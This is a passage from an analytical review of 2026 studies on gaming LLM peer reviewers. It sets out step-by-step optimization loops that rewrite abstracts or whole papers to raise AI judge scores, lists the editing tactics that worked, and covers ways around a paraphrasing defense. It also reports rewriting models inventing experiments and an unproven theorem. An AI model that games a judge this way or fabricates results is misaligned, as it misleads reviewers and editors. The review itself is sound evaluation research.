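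Other recent work suggests that in-context reward hacking persists. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from faulty tests on their computer programs and found that even the latest models often changed correct code to fit the feedback. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that revised prompts for a working product. The optimizer identified keywords the judge favored and wrapped every answer in boilerplate full of them, which raised the score without adding any content.

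Studies comparing model judges with experts on revised texts have had mixed results. *iRULER* (2026) is a system that helps people revise their writing with a rubric. Two university writing tutors graded essays alongside its model, and the model's total scores agreed with theirs at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A good rubric judge can evidently score revised essays much as experts do, at least when people do the revising.

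Patent drafts gave a less reassuring result. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 revised drafts for nine inventions over four rounds. In its fastest mode, scores rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with a judge's comments and to 6.33 without them. A patent attorney also graded 22 drafts and scored them 1.85 points lower than the judge on average. The attorney's and judge's scores correlated strongly for figures (0.83) but hardly at all for the strength of the legal claims (0.10), which would matter most to an attorney. As with grammar and depth in the essays, the judge was more reliable on the parts that are easier to check.

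## Searching for the abstract that scores highest

The essay loop could invent a best friend for the writer because the judge had no facts to check the essay against. A scientific paper allows a stricter test, in which a loop rewrites only the abstract and a judge reviews the whole paper again with the methods, data and results unchanged. Each review starts from a new prompt, so no editing history can mislead the judge. Two studies from 2026 used this design. Kaneko ran a long search with up to 2,048 reviews per paper. Li and colleagues, in their study of gaming peer review, ran a short one that cost about a dollar.

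The abstract can strongly influence a judge, even though it made up only about 3.5% of the text in the conference papers that Li and colleagues tested. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, cite studies in which language models scored articles from titles and abstracts about as accurately as from full texts, or more accurately.

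### The two searches

Kaneko's attack works as follows.

1. The attacker model paraphrases the original abstract eight times, without any feedback.
2. Two filters discard unsuitable paraphrases. One uses BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through a language model's internal representations, and requires a similarity of at least 0.85 to the original. The other uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, and allows at most 1.2 times the original's value.
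3. The program inserts each remaining abstract into the paper, and the judge reviews the resulting PDF eight times. The average rating is the abstract's score. (The first batch gets one review per abstract.)
4. The attacker model receives the original abstract and eight earlier paraphrases with their scores, and writes eight new ones that should score higher.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 32 rounds. The result is the highest-scoring abstract from any round.

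The paper is inconsistent about step 4. In the text, the attacker model sees the paraphrases from the previous round, but in the pseudocode it sees the eight best so far. The pseudocode version would be closer to OPRO.

Li and colleagues used hill climbing, which keeps only the best version so far, as in the deposit example. Their search ran for five rounds, usually with four candidates per round and six reviews of each. It took about five minutes and cost about one dollar for a typical conference paper.

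The search used three strategies. Meaning-preserving rephrasing must keep every claim and qualification, and the model that does the rephrasing also checks that it has done so. Rewriting produces a new abstract from a summary of the whole paper, so it can bring in results that the old abstract left out. Its instructions rule out hype and give ordinary writing advice, such as stating a clear problem, concrete contributions and specific methods. Overclaiming strengthens the claims, but its instructions are milder than the name suggests. They call for stronger framing and less hedging but forbid invented results and unjustified claims of a breakthrough.

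Only the meaning-preserving strategy's prompt shows the attacker model earlier versions of the abstract with their scores. In the other two strategies, the model receives no scores, and the feedback only determines which abstract it rewrites next.

### Gains from the long search

For each of five conferences, Kaneko collected 128 preprints from 2025 that were in the conference's format but that it had not accepted. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4, which used each conference's reviewing instructions. The attacker models were the same three plus two openly available models, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. The last column of the table shows the lowest and highest average scores among the attacker models.

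| Conference | Scale | Original | Plain paraphrasing | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 1–5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.8–3.8 |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0–3.7 |
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2–6.4 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4–5.7 |

These gains are large for a change of abstract. ICLR's acceptance threshold lies between 5 and 6, so the best searches moved the average paper from below the threshold to slightly above it. At NeurIPS the largest gain was 2.5 points, half the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

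Generating the same number of paraphrases without feedback raised the score by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Kaneko concludes that the larger gains come from the judge's feedback. PAIR's original test lacked this comparison with plain repetition. The comparison is fair if the baseline's score is that of the best paraphrase, but if it is an average over paraphrases, the search had the advantage of selecting its best version. The paper doesn't specify which was used.

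Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 256 candidates can inflate the winner's score. If all 256 were equally good and single reviews had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, an average of eight reviews would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the highest of the 256 averages would overstate the abstract's true score by about 0.6 points. Scoring the chosen abstract again would remove this error. The table averages three reviewer runs, but the paper doesn't state whether they took place after the selection.

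The choice of papers could also have inflated the gains. Kaneko kept only papers that the AI judge had scored below half the maximum. Some of them probably scored low by chance and would have scored higher on a second review without any changes.

A larger experiment shows how strong this effect can be. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models rewrote 120 full papers to make their framing stronger or weaker. When GPT-5 mini had first rated a paper 4 or 5, GPT-5.5's weaker versions still scored 0.49 points higher on average. When it had first rated a paper 8 or more, even the stronger versions scored 0.76 points lower. The study collected roughly one review per version from each judge and prompt, so chance could affect the scores a lot.

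The table in Kaneko's paper also contradicts the text on whether reading the full paper helps the attacker model. The three commercial models ran twice, once with the whole PDF and once with only the abstract. According to the text, results were better with the whole PDF, but in the table the scores labeled abstract-only are higher in all 15 comparisons. The labels are probably swapped, because the scores for OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, which could not read PDFs and ran only with the abstract, appear in the position labeled full paper.

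If the labels are swapped, the text is right and access to the full paper added 0.1 to 0.8 points. This would affect how to interpret the gains, because a model that has read the paper can describe it more accurately or mention a stronger result, while a model that has only the abstract can do little more than reword it.

### Success rates from the short search

Li and colleagues used GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each as both attacker and judge. Their main results cover 80 rejected papers: 40 written by people and submitted to ICLR 2025, and 40 written by AI systems and submitted to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-generated research. The judge reviewed each paper eight times with the original abstract and eight times with the final one. The search uses six reviews per candidate abstract, so these sets of eight appear to be new reviews.

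A paper counted as a success if its average rating rose and a one-sided significance test gave p < 0.05, meaning that a rise this clear would occur less than 5% of the time if the abstract made no difference. With the best of the three strategies chosen for each paper, about 38% of papers succeeded. Without the significance test the figure was above 60%, but chance alone could produce a figure that high. If rewriting had no effect, the averages for a paper's original abstract and its three rewrites would all come from the same distribution. The original would be highest only a quarter of the time, so up to 75% of papers would appear to improve with at least one strategy. The 38% is much harder to explain by luck, since three tests with a 5% false-alarm rate produce a false success for at most 15% of papers.

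Among the successes, the average rating rose by 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. An author who tries the method shouldn't expect that much, because these averages exclude the failures, and a small gain rarely passes a significance test with eight reviews on each side. If the ratings of the other 62% of papers didn't change, the average gain over all papers would be about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT. These gains are close to the 0.46 and 0.27 points that Yang and colleagues obtained when they reran Kaneko's method against two Claude models.

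Rewriting worked best of the three strategies with both judges, by a wide margin for GPT 5.4 Mini and a smaller one for Gemini. It allows the most freedom both to describe the paper better and to find phrasing that the judge happens to score highly.

Scores were easier to raise for papers with low initial ratings. More than half of the papers initially rated below 4 counted as successes, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points. For those rated from 4 to 7, fewer than 30% were successes and the average gain was about 0.75 points. Li and colleagues infer that AI reviewers are especially unstable on papers they initially reject. Part of the difference may again come from unlucky first scores, although luck affects an average of eight reviews less than it affects a single review.

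The search succeeded substantially more often on papers by people than on papers by AI systems when it used rewriting and meaning-preserving rephrasing. Li and colleagues suggest that AI-written papers may already be close to the style the judge prefers. If so, part of the gain on human-written papers comes from turning their prose into model prose, which any rewrite by a model would do.

### Journal papers and a larger budget

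The researchers also ran the rewriting strategy on 20 medical and health papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, using a reviewing rubric based on *Nature*'s. With Gemini 3 Flash, 20% of papers counted as successes, and their average gain was 0.66 points. With GPT 5.4 Mini, 5% did, and the gain was one point.

These percentages represent four papers and one paper. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce one success in 20 by chance, so the GPT result is no evidence that the method worked on journal papers. Li and colleagues note that the journal papers were about twice as long as the conference papers, and that the abstract made up only 1.5% of them. But the journal had also accepted these papers, and the rubric was different, so length may not explain the lower success rates.

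The researchers also ran a much longer search on one conference paper. The short search with Gemini 3 Flash had raised its rating by about half a point, which wasn't significant. A search of 50 rounds, with four candidates per round and eight reviews per candidate, added about one more point. The longer search used 1,600 queries, but it's unclear how many more that is than the short search used, because the study reports six reviews per candidate for the short search in one place and three in another. A single paper can't show how often a longer search helps. The researchers also picked this paper because the first short search had failed, so a second short search might have done better too.

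### Transfer to other judges

Kaneko measured transfer by scoring each final abstract with the judge that had guided the search and with the other judges. The figures below are averages across all five conferences, even though the conferences use different scales. The original papers averaged 2.7.

| Model | Same judge | Different judge | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.5 | 53% |
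| Gemini 2.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 61% |

Kaneko argues that the search finds weaknesses common to many models instead of fitting one model's peculiarities. The figures only partly support this, because between 39% and 69% of the gain disappeared when the judge changed. The rest of the gain may not come from a shared weakness either, since an abstract that explains the paper better should also score higher with other judges, including human ones.

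The success of OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, which only wrote the paraphrases, shows that the writer and the judge can be different models. The paper also cites it as a sign that attackers don't need to know the reviewing model, but the loop still received its scores from the actual judge. Gains were larger when a model judged its own paraphrases, clearly for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 and slightly for Gemini 2.5.

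Li and colleagues tested whether the gains transferred to larger models from the same developer, to models from the other developer and to reviewing prompts with more or less guidance. Success rates generally fell, but the average gain among successes stayed about the same, which they treat as a sign that different systems have similar sensitivities. The stable average is weak evidence for that, because under any judge a paper counts as a success only if its score rises by a sizable amount. If the abstracts have less effect on a new judge, fewer papers enter the average, but those that do still have large gains. The drop in the success rate is therefore a better measure of how much of the effect is lost.

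### Why soundness rose more than presentation

The judge in the short search also rated each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. Soundness and contribution rose more than presentation, even though the experiments had not changed and a new abstract would most plausibly improve presentation. In one published example, a rephrasing that preserved the meaning raised a paper's overall rating from 3 to 6. The new review had more positive comments, fewer listed weaknesses, and higher scores for soundness and contribution.

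Li and colleagues conclude that the new abstracts inflated the judge's ratings of the science itself. Several features of the scoring make the pattern less surprising. Like the essay judge, this judge gives all its ratings in one call, so they aren't independent. The presentation score covers the writing of the whole paper, most of which stayed the same. The soundness rubric covers whether the evidence supports the central claims, so an abstract that states those claims more precisely could deserve a higher soundness score without new data. This last explanation doesn't fit overclaiming, which makes claims the evidence supports less well and still raised ratings.

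Other studies suggest that judges treat confident framing as a sign of better science. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* compared strongly and weakly framed versions of the same paper. When the rewrite changed claims of novelty or the emphasis on evidence, the two versions' scores differed more on contribution and soundness than on presentation. A general preference for model prose can't explain the difference, because a model rewrote both versions.

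Kousha and Thelwall found a related pattern in 99,245 journal articles from a UK research assessment. They searched the abstracts for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty. Abstracts with such a phrase received higher ChatGPT scores in all four main subject groups, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigor. They note that articles that claim novelty may be more novel, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores. But articles with the phrases tended to rank higher by ChatGPT's scores than by their departments' average scores in the official assessment, which suggests that the phrases had some influence.

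Fluency doesn't seem to explain the gains. In the short search, the rewriting strategy produced abstracts that were slightly less predictable than the originals to GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains don't come from better communication alone. But predictability is a poor measure of clarity, because an abstract that names a specific method or result may be both clearer and harder to predict.

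The ratings also became more consistent after rewriting and meaning-preserving rephrasing. This could mislead an editor who treats agreement among AI reviews as a sign of reliability, because the reviews would agree more closely on an inflated rating.

In Kaneko's data, by contrast, larger score gains barely correlated with more positive reviews, as measured by an automatic sentiment classifier. The two should rise together if a judge's rating follows from the strengths and weaknesses in its review. But a sentiment classifier may miss the difference between a minor and a fatal criticism, so the result is only weak evidence that the ratings no longer followed from the stated reasons.

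### Undoing the gain with another paraphrase

If a high score depends on an abstract's exact wording, the judge's operator can paraphrase the abstract before review. Kaneko tested this defense by paraphrasing the optimized abstracts once more. Their scores fell but stayed above those of the original papers.

An operator wouldn't normally know which part of a paper a loop had tuned, so a second test paraphrased between one and ten randomly chosen paragraphs outside the abstract. This also lowered the scores, though by a smaller amount, and the drop grew with the number of paragraphs paraphrased.

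Paraphrasing the winning abstract removed only part of its gain. A paraphrase should preserve better reasons or a more complete account of the results, but break a phrase that happens to trigger high scores. This suggests that the lost part of the gain came from exploiting the judge, while the rest could have come from persuasion or from an exploit that survives paraphrasing, such as a more confident tone. The drop could also have occurred because the abstract was selected partly for a lucky score, and the new reviews of the paraphrase removed that luck. The paraphrase may also have made the abstract worse.

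The test with random paragraphs makes the clue harder to interpret, because the scores fell even though those paraphrases left the tuned wording in place. Perhaps the abstract worked only in combination with the surrounding text, which is roughly Kaneko's view, or perhaps paraphrasing good academic prose lowers its score. Running the same paraphrases on unoptimized papers would distinguish between these explanations. It would also show how much the defense hurts honest authors, since the judge would be assessing words they didn't write.

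A determined author could also adapt to this defense by having the loop paraphrase every candidate before scoring it, to find abstracts that still score high after being paraphrased. Li and colleagues expect a similar technique, optimizing against several models or prompts at once, to improve transfer.

### Equal merit was an assumption

Neither study asked people whether the papers with new abstracts deserved higher scores. Kaneko had three doctoral students compare 64 abstracts with their originals and rate, from 0 to 2, whether the meaning was the same and whether the text read naturally. The students also rated abstracts rewritten by PAIR and plain paraphrases.

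| Method | Same meaning | Natural language |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrasing | 1.5–1.8 | 1.5–1.8 |
| PAIR | 0.5–0.7 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Kaneko's search | 1.7–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest of the three students' averages. PAIR, which has no meaning filter, often changed what the abstract reported. Kaneko's search kept the meaning about as well as plain paraphrasing did, but not perfectly. A student whose ratings averaged 1.7 found some change of meaning in 15% to 30% of the abstracts. With gains this large, it would be useful to know whether the altered abstracts gained the most.

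For the ICLR papers, Kaneko also compared the judges' scores with those of the conference's human reviewers. With the original abstracts, the judges scored the papers 0.4 points lower than the reviewers had. After the search, the judges' scores were 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than the reviewers'. Kaneko concludes that the attack produces inflated scores that don't match human judgment.

The AI scores rose from near the human level to well above it. But the human reviewers read only the original abstracts, so the comparison can't show whether they would also have scored the new versions higher. Even the close match at the start is uncertain, because choosing papers with low AI scores lowers the AI average relative to the human one.

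Li and colleagues used no human raters. Their definition of the attack requires the paper's merit to stay the same, and they argue that it does because only the abstract changes. This is convincing for the underlying science, which the abstract can't affect, but less so for the score a careful reviewer would give, because reviewers also learn from the abstract what a paper claims and why it matters.

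The assumption is most plausible for rephrasing that preserves meaning, although the model that wrote the rephrased text was also the only one to check it. It is less plausible for rewriting, because an expert might also give a higher score to an abstract that now mentions the paper's best result. It is also less plausible for overclaiming, because an expert who compares the abstract with the results might lower the score.

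## Rewriting a whole paper for an AI reviewer

The abstract makes up only a few percent of a paper. A loop that can also edit the introduction, discussion and captions can change much more text and has more opportunities to alter what the paper claims. Three studies from 2026 let a model edit whole papers. One used a single rewrite, one made ten rounds of small edits, and one ran a search that used reviews of earlier versions to plan each round. All three gave the attacker model the judge's written comments, whereas the abstract searches had relied on scores.

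### A single rewrite

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method it calls paper laundering. A program gives a language model a paper's source file and one AI review of the paper, and prompts it to write a complete new version that will score higher. The program then compiles the new version and sends it to the AI reviewer. This costs about $0.25 per paper.

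The researchers drew 60 papers at random from submissions to the conference ICLR 2026. They tested all 24 combinations of four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter. Gains tended to be larger with the GPT reviewers than with Claude, perhaps because models favor prose from their own family and both rewriters were GPT models.

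Because the sample was random, lucky and unlucky first scores should roughly cancel out, unlike in Kaneko's sample of low-scoring papers.

Some of the rewrites changed the science. The prompts told the model to keep all figures and tables, but also to address every weakness in the review and add missing comparisons and details. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers that had gained at least one point. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions, but one rewrite added a section of invented experimental results and another added a theorem without a proof. The average gain therefore combines the effects of rewording and fabrication, which the study can't separate.

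Across all 60 papers, the average rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It also added about 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The researchers treat these word counts as evidence that the gains came from style, but counting words can't detect an invented result.

In response to the objection that laundering improves papers, they agree that AI can make papers more readable, but argue that these edits serve the AI reviewer's preferences and that nobody checks them. Widespread laundering would also make papers more alike. After rewriting, the abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to one another on a standard measure of text similarity.

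### Ten rounds of small edits

Hatzel and colleagues point out that the laundering prompts don't limit the model to cosmetic changes. Their own loop has tighter controls. They used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system of the main conferences on language processing, and about a third of these had been rejected. Qwen3.6-35B was both reviewer and editor.

The loop ran for ten rounds. In each round, the model reviewed the paper and proposed one edit to address one weakness. Each edit had to be one of a fixed set of types, such as clarifying, simplifying or restructuring. Another call to the model checked the edit's type and whether the text it replaced was in the paper. If the edit passed, the loop applied it without testing whether it raised the score.

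The researchers compared three editing prompts with a control in which the model repeatedly reviewed the unedited paper. The table compares the first overall score with the score after ten rounds.

| Setting | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| "Default" editing | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| "Adversarial" editing, fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| "Constrained" editing, cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |

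The study's headline result is that scores rose for 36% of papers after constrained editing. But scores also rose for 27% of papers without any edits, so editing increased the share by only about 9 percentage points. It also lowered the share of papers with falling scores by about 6 percentage points. The average gain was a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by statistical convention, and was larger for rejected papers (0.32 standard deviations) than for accepted ones (0.13).

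The reviewer's scores were noisy. When it reviewed each unedited paper three times with the same prompt, 79% of papers received at least two different scores. A loop that makes one small edit per round and never discards a bad one can easily have an effect too small to detect amid this noise.

Scores did not rise more when the editor was allowed to fabricate. It almost always described additional experiments or comparisons. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that safety training kept the model from inventing stronger evidence. Safety training can only be part of the explanation, because the model was still willing to describe experiments that nobody ran.

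The researchers also report that the default prompt, which they based on the laundering study, had no significant effect. However, two prompts seem to be swapped in the paper's appendix. The prompt labeled "constrained" closely follows the laundering prompt, and the one labeled "default" asks for minor edits. If only the appendix is wrong, the conclusion stands, but if the results use the same labels, the prompt based on the laundering study worked best.

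### A search guided by reviews

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, by Yang and colleagues, uses a method called adversarial repackaging, in which an attacker model can rewrite a paper's framing and rephrase its methods and analysis but cannot change the evidence. The researchers assembled more than 500 recent preprints not yet published in a journal or conference, leaving out those with very low or very high AI scores. The same model served as both attacker and reviewer, working from ICLR's reviewing guidelines.

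The process starts with three reviews of the original paper. Each round then has six stages:

1. **Profile.** A helper model reads the reviews and the paper. It lists the points that recur across reviews, with their frequency and severity.
2. **Plan.** The attacker model chooses from a list of 21 editing strategies to address the remaining criticisms. It must respond to severe ones, avoid approaches that backfired earlier, and protect the strengths that reviewers have praised.
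3. **Edit and compile.** The helper edits the source file and produces a new PDF.
4. **Review.** The reviewer writes three new reviews of the PDF.
5. **Evaluate.** An evaluator model compares the new reviews with those of the original paper.
6. **Update.** The new version replaces the best one so far if it passes the acceptance rule. Otherwise, the loop discards it but records what happened.

The loop runs for at most eight rounds. Its acceptance rule uses the text of the reviews as well as the score. The evaluator rates the change in praise, *p*, and the change in the severity of criticism, *c*, each from −10 to +10. A new version must satisfy three conditions:

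p > 1, c < 1 and p − c > 0.8

It must also beat the best version so far on this selection score:

0.8 × average rating + 0.2 × (p − c)

The rule can select a version with a lower rating if its reviews are more positive. Suppose one version has an average rating of 5, with *p* = 3 and *c* = −2. Its selection score is 4 + 1 = 5. Another version has an average rating of 5.5, with *p* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.5. Its selection score is 4.4 + 0.2 = 4.6, so the loop selects the first version.

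The main text describes the evaluator as a separate model, chosen to avoid biases shared with the reviewer and attacker. According to the appendix, it was always Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three reviewers and attackers. A full run uses 27 reviews, three of the original paper and three in each of the eight rounds. The evaluator adds another 32 calls, with three comparisons and a summary in each round.

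### How much the score rose

Ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten across the three reviewers. For 75.1% of papers, the average rating rose by at least one point, which counted as a successful attack.

| Reviewer | Original | Final | Gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | +1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | +1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | +0.91 | 58.4% |

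The ICLR form only allows ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a one-point gain is a small improvement. It takes a single step, from 5 to 6, and is enough to count as a success. The step from 3 to 5 adds two points.

The gain is large, however, compared with the difference between accepted and rejected papers. When the same models reviewed 64 older ICLR papers, they rated the accepted ones 0.94 to 1.17 points higher on average than the rejected ones. For both Claude reviewers, repackaging added more than this difference.

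Random variation in the reviewer's scores can explain only a little of the gain. The paper doesn't specify whether the final ratings come from fresh reviews or from the ones the loop used for selection. But repeated reviews of the same manuscript differed so little that picking the highest-scoring of eight equally good versions would add only about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

### The comparison with simpler methods

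Yang and colleagues also ran three simpler methods on a subset of the papers, with the two Claude models as reviewers. The table gives the average gain and the success rate.

| Method | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite, after Baumann and colleagues | +0.33, 30.0% | +0.25, 28.3% |
| Abstract search, after Kaneko | +0.46, 36.7% | +0.27, 30.0% |
| Research agent | +0.90, 53.3% | +0.55, 41.7% |
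| Adversarial repackaging | +1.53, 86.7% | +1.02, 73.3% |

The comparison with Kaneko's method used a shorter search than the original. The rerun produced 24 abstracts per paper, in 8 rounds of 3 candidates, whereas Kaneko's own runs produced 256. A full-length search might have gained more.

The most informative comparison is with the research agent, which used the same model and the same number of rounds and reviews as the attack but was not told to game the reviewer. It achieved 59% of the attack's gain with Sonnet 4 and 54% with Sonnet 4.5. An author who just asks a model to keep revising a paper could therefore get more than half the gain without intending to manipulate anyone.

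But the agent worked from a fixed set of edits that included stronger contribution lists, rewritten abstracts and longer discussions. These three were also among the edits used most often in the attack. The agent's gain may therefore be larger than ordinary revision would achieve.

Unlike the agent, the full attack had an adversarial goal, chose strategies in response to the reviews, and used the acceptance rule. Because the agent lacked all three, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The paper nevertheless concludes that iteration, full-paper editing and strategy selection are all necessary. Establishing that would require removing them one at a time.

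A later experiment casts doubt on the value of the comments. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li and colleagues (not the team that searched for abstracts) had two models rewrite 120 papers twice. In one version, the model received a review between the two passes, and in the other it didn't. Across five reviewers, the papers revised with a review scored 0.04 points lower on average than those revised without one. Further passes brought diminishing gains.

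In that experiment, the comments came from the rewriting model, which was usually not the model that gave the final score. But when GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the comments didn't help either. The choice of rewriter mattered much more. A single rewrite that strengthened six aspects of the presentation raised the score by 0.38 points with Opus 4.8 as the rewriter, but by only 0.03 with GPT-5.5.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The rewriters in the later study had one chance to use a review, and the researchers kept the result whether it was better or worse. Adversarial repackaging allowed up to eight versions and kept the best one. Its advantage may come more from this selection than from the comments.

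### Praise and criticism

The evaluator's ratings suggest that rewriting increased praise more reliably than it softened criticism. Praise increased in 86.1% of rounds and decreased in 12.4%. Criticism became milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in 31.6%. In 18.4% of rounds, praise became stronger and criticism became harsher.

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are easier to impress than to convince. In 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose, criticism had also become more severe. The researchers call this swamping, because new strengths outweigh the weaknesses in the reviewer's overall rating.

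Criticism was also the main reason the loop rejected versions. According to the project page by Yang and colleagues, praise still increased in 79.9% of the rounds without an update, but criticism became harsher in 45.3% of them.

These percentages of improved rounds partly reflect earlier successes. Each round starts from the best version so far, but the evaluator always compares the new version with the original paper. In a later round, the reviews can therefore contain more praise than the original ones even if the latest edit did harm.

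The study also counts harsher criticism as backfiring, but doesn't report how often criticism would get harsher by chance. If the evaluator compared two sets of reviews of the same unedited paper, one set would usually seem somewhat harsher, and about half the time it would be the second. The study's rate of 31.6% is lower than that. Some edits probably did attract criticism, but we can't tell how many from this figure.

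A competent human reviewer might show a similar asymmetry, because rewriting can make a paper's merits easier to see but can't supply a missing experiment. The persistent criticism is therefore partly a good sign, since it suggests the AI reviewers still responded to gaps in the evidence. The swamping effect is more worrying, because their overall ratings could rise even as they described those gaps more severely.

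### Which edits worked

The loop accepted 30.8% of all revised versions. The table shows how this share varied with the edits a round contained.

| Edit | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Rewriting related work to stress what is new | 49.3% |
| Expanding the discussion of existing results | 44.9% |
| Removing self-deprecating words | 40.0% |
| Reframing the abstract | 37.4% |
| Strengthening the list of contributions | 36.8% |
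| Formatting tables | 29.8% |
| Polishing sentences | 27.8% |
| Presenting the method in an algorithm box | 26.5% |

A stronger list of contributions appeared in 87.2% of the first successful rounds, but its acceptance rate was much lower. Yang and colleagues infer that such lists help start the rise in score, while changes to related work and discussion sustain it. They conclude more broadly that reframing a paper works better than polishing it.

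However, the attacker model chose the edits and usually combined several in one round. It may have routinely added contribution lists early on, when there was the most room for improvement. An edit may also have a high acceptance rate because the attacker tends to pair it with other effective edits. Removing words such as "modest" and "preliminary" doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since the paper classifies it as a surface edit but it had the third-highest acceptance rate.

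Li and colleagues avoided these problems by changing one aspect of a paper at a time, in opposite directions. Emphasizing the reported comparisons raised the score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Using more sophisticated vocabulary and sentence structure, or simpler language, made almost no difference.

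This supports the view that framing matters more than polish, although single changes had small effects. It also suggests that describing work cautiously may lower a paper's score more than describing it boldly raises it. Contribution lists again looked less important than they had early on. Highlighting the contributions added 0.19 points, but working them into the narrative also added 0.05.

### A paper that rose from 3 to 6

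Yang and colleagues follow one paper through the process. It proposes a measure of how much information survives when software compresses complex data into a few dimensions. Its experiments covered two datasets and five compression methods. Sonnet 4.5 first rated the paper 3, a reject, and listed six weaknesses. It gave the rewritten version a 6, just above the acceptance threshold. The scores for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3 out of 4.

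| Original criticism | Edit | New review |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with other information measures | Explains why one alternative is impractical | Milder criticism |
| Only two datasets | Calls them "complementary data regimes" | Milder criticism, plus praise using the same phrase |
| No analysis of computing cost | Adds an analysis to the discussion | Criticism gone |
| No clear guidance for users | Expands the discussion and admits limitations | Praise for practical usefulness |
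| Theory not rigorous | Restates a known bound as a formal proposition | Milder criticism |
| High correlation with an existing measure | Presents the new measure as complementary | Criticism gone |

The new review also contained two new criticisms, both matching limitations that the attacker had added to the discussion. The researchers call these limitations decoys because they seem to have directed the reviewer toward weaknesses the attacker had chosen.

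The reviewer also adopted the paper's description of itself. It first credited the work with addressing "a genuine gap", but in the new review it called the work the first measure of its kind, as the revised paper did. The Yang and colleagues project page shows a similar change in the summaries. In the original summary, the authors "argue" that existing measures overlook information, while in the new one this is presented as fact.

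The researchers conclude that the reviewer mistook the appearance of solving a problem for a solution. The datasets are a convincing example, since there were still only two. Computing cost is a weaker one. The reviewer had complained that the paper didn't analyze it, and the revised paper did, so the criticism deserved to disappear if the analysis was correct. An author can likewise add guidance for users in writing.

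Some of these edits are borderline under the editing rules. The attacker isn't allowed to alter equations or proofs, but here it added a formal proposition with a proof. The researchers count this as a change in presentation because the mathematics wasn't new, but a reader might regard a correct, explicit statement of the theory as an improvement in substance.

### Alternative explanations

The appendix to *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* considers three other explanations for the gains. One is that the revised papers are clearer and deserve their higher scores. Yang and colleagues accept that clarity can justify a better review, but argue that the reviewers also judged the science to be stronger when the revisions had not improved it. Their evidence is the case above and the evaluator's ratings of praise and criticism.

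The ratings can't show whether the new praise was deserved. The evaluator had instructions to rate how favorable the reviews had become, and explicitly not to judge whether they were correct. No human reviewers scored the papers before and after the rewrite.

Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which. They rated how well five aspects of the content matched, from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same).

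| Aspect | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experimental setup | 1.93 |
| Method | 1.87 |
| Core contribution | 1.63 |
| Results and evidence | 1.60 |
| Conclusions and main claims | 0.97 |

Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the study's own standard for preserved content, an average of at least 80% of the maximum rating. The researchers still conclude that the scientific content stayed the same, because the largest differences were in conclusions and claims, which they regard as framing. But a paper's main claims are part of its content, and a rating of 0.97 means that, on average, the raters saw a partial difference in what the papers claimed. Many of the edits therefore changed the content, even if they left the data and methods alone.

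This weakens the argument that the gains came from presentation alone. The higher scores may still be undeserved, because the ratings don't show whether the new claims fit the evidence better or worse. The researchers acknowledge that the same edit can clarify one paper and oversell another.

The study gives good evidence against the next explanation, random variation. The average gain was far larger than the differences between repeated reviews of the same paper. The reviewers' scores also correlated moderately with those of human reviewers on the 64 older papers, at 0.58 to 0.61, so they were not arbitrary. However, this evidence doesn't answer the objection about clarity, because a stable score can still be wrong.

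The attack might still work only on a particular model or reviewing form, so the researchers had each model review papers that the loop had optimized against the others. The table shows the average gains.

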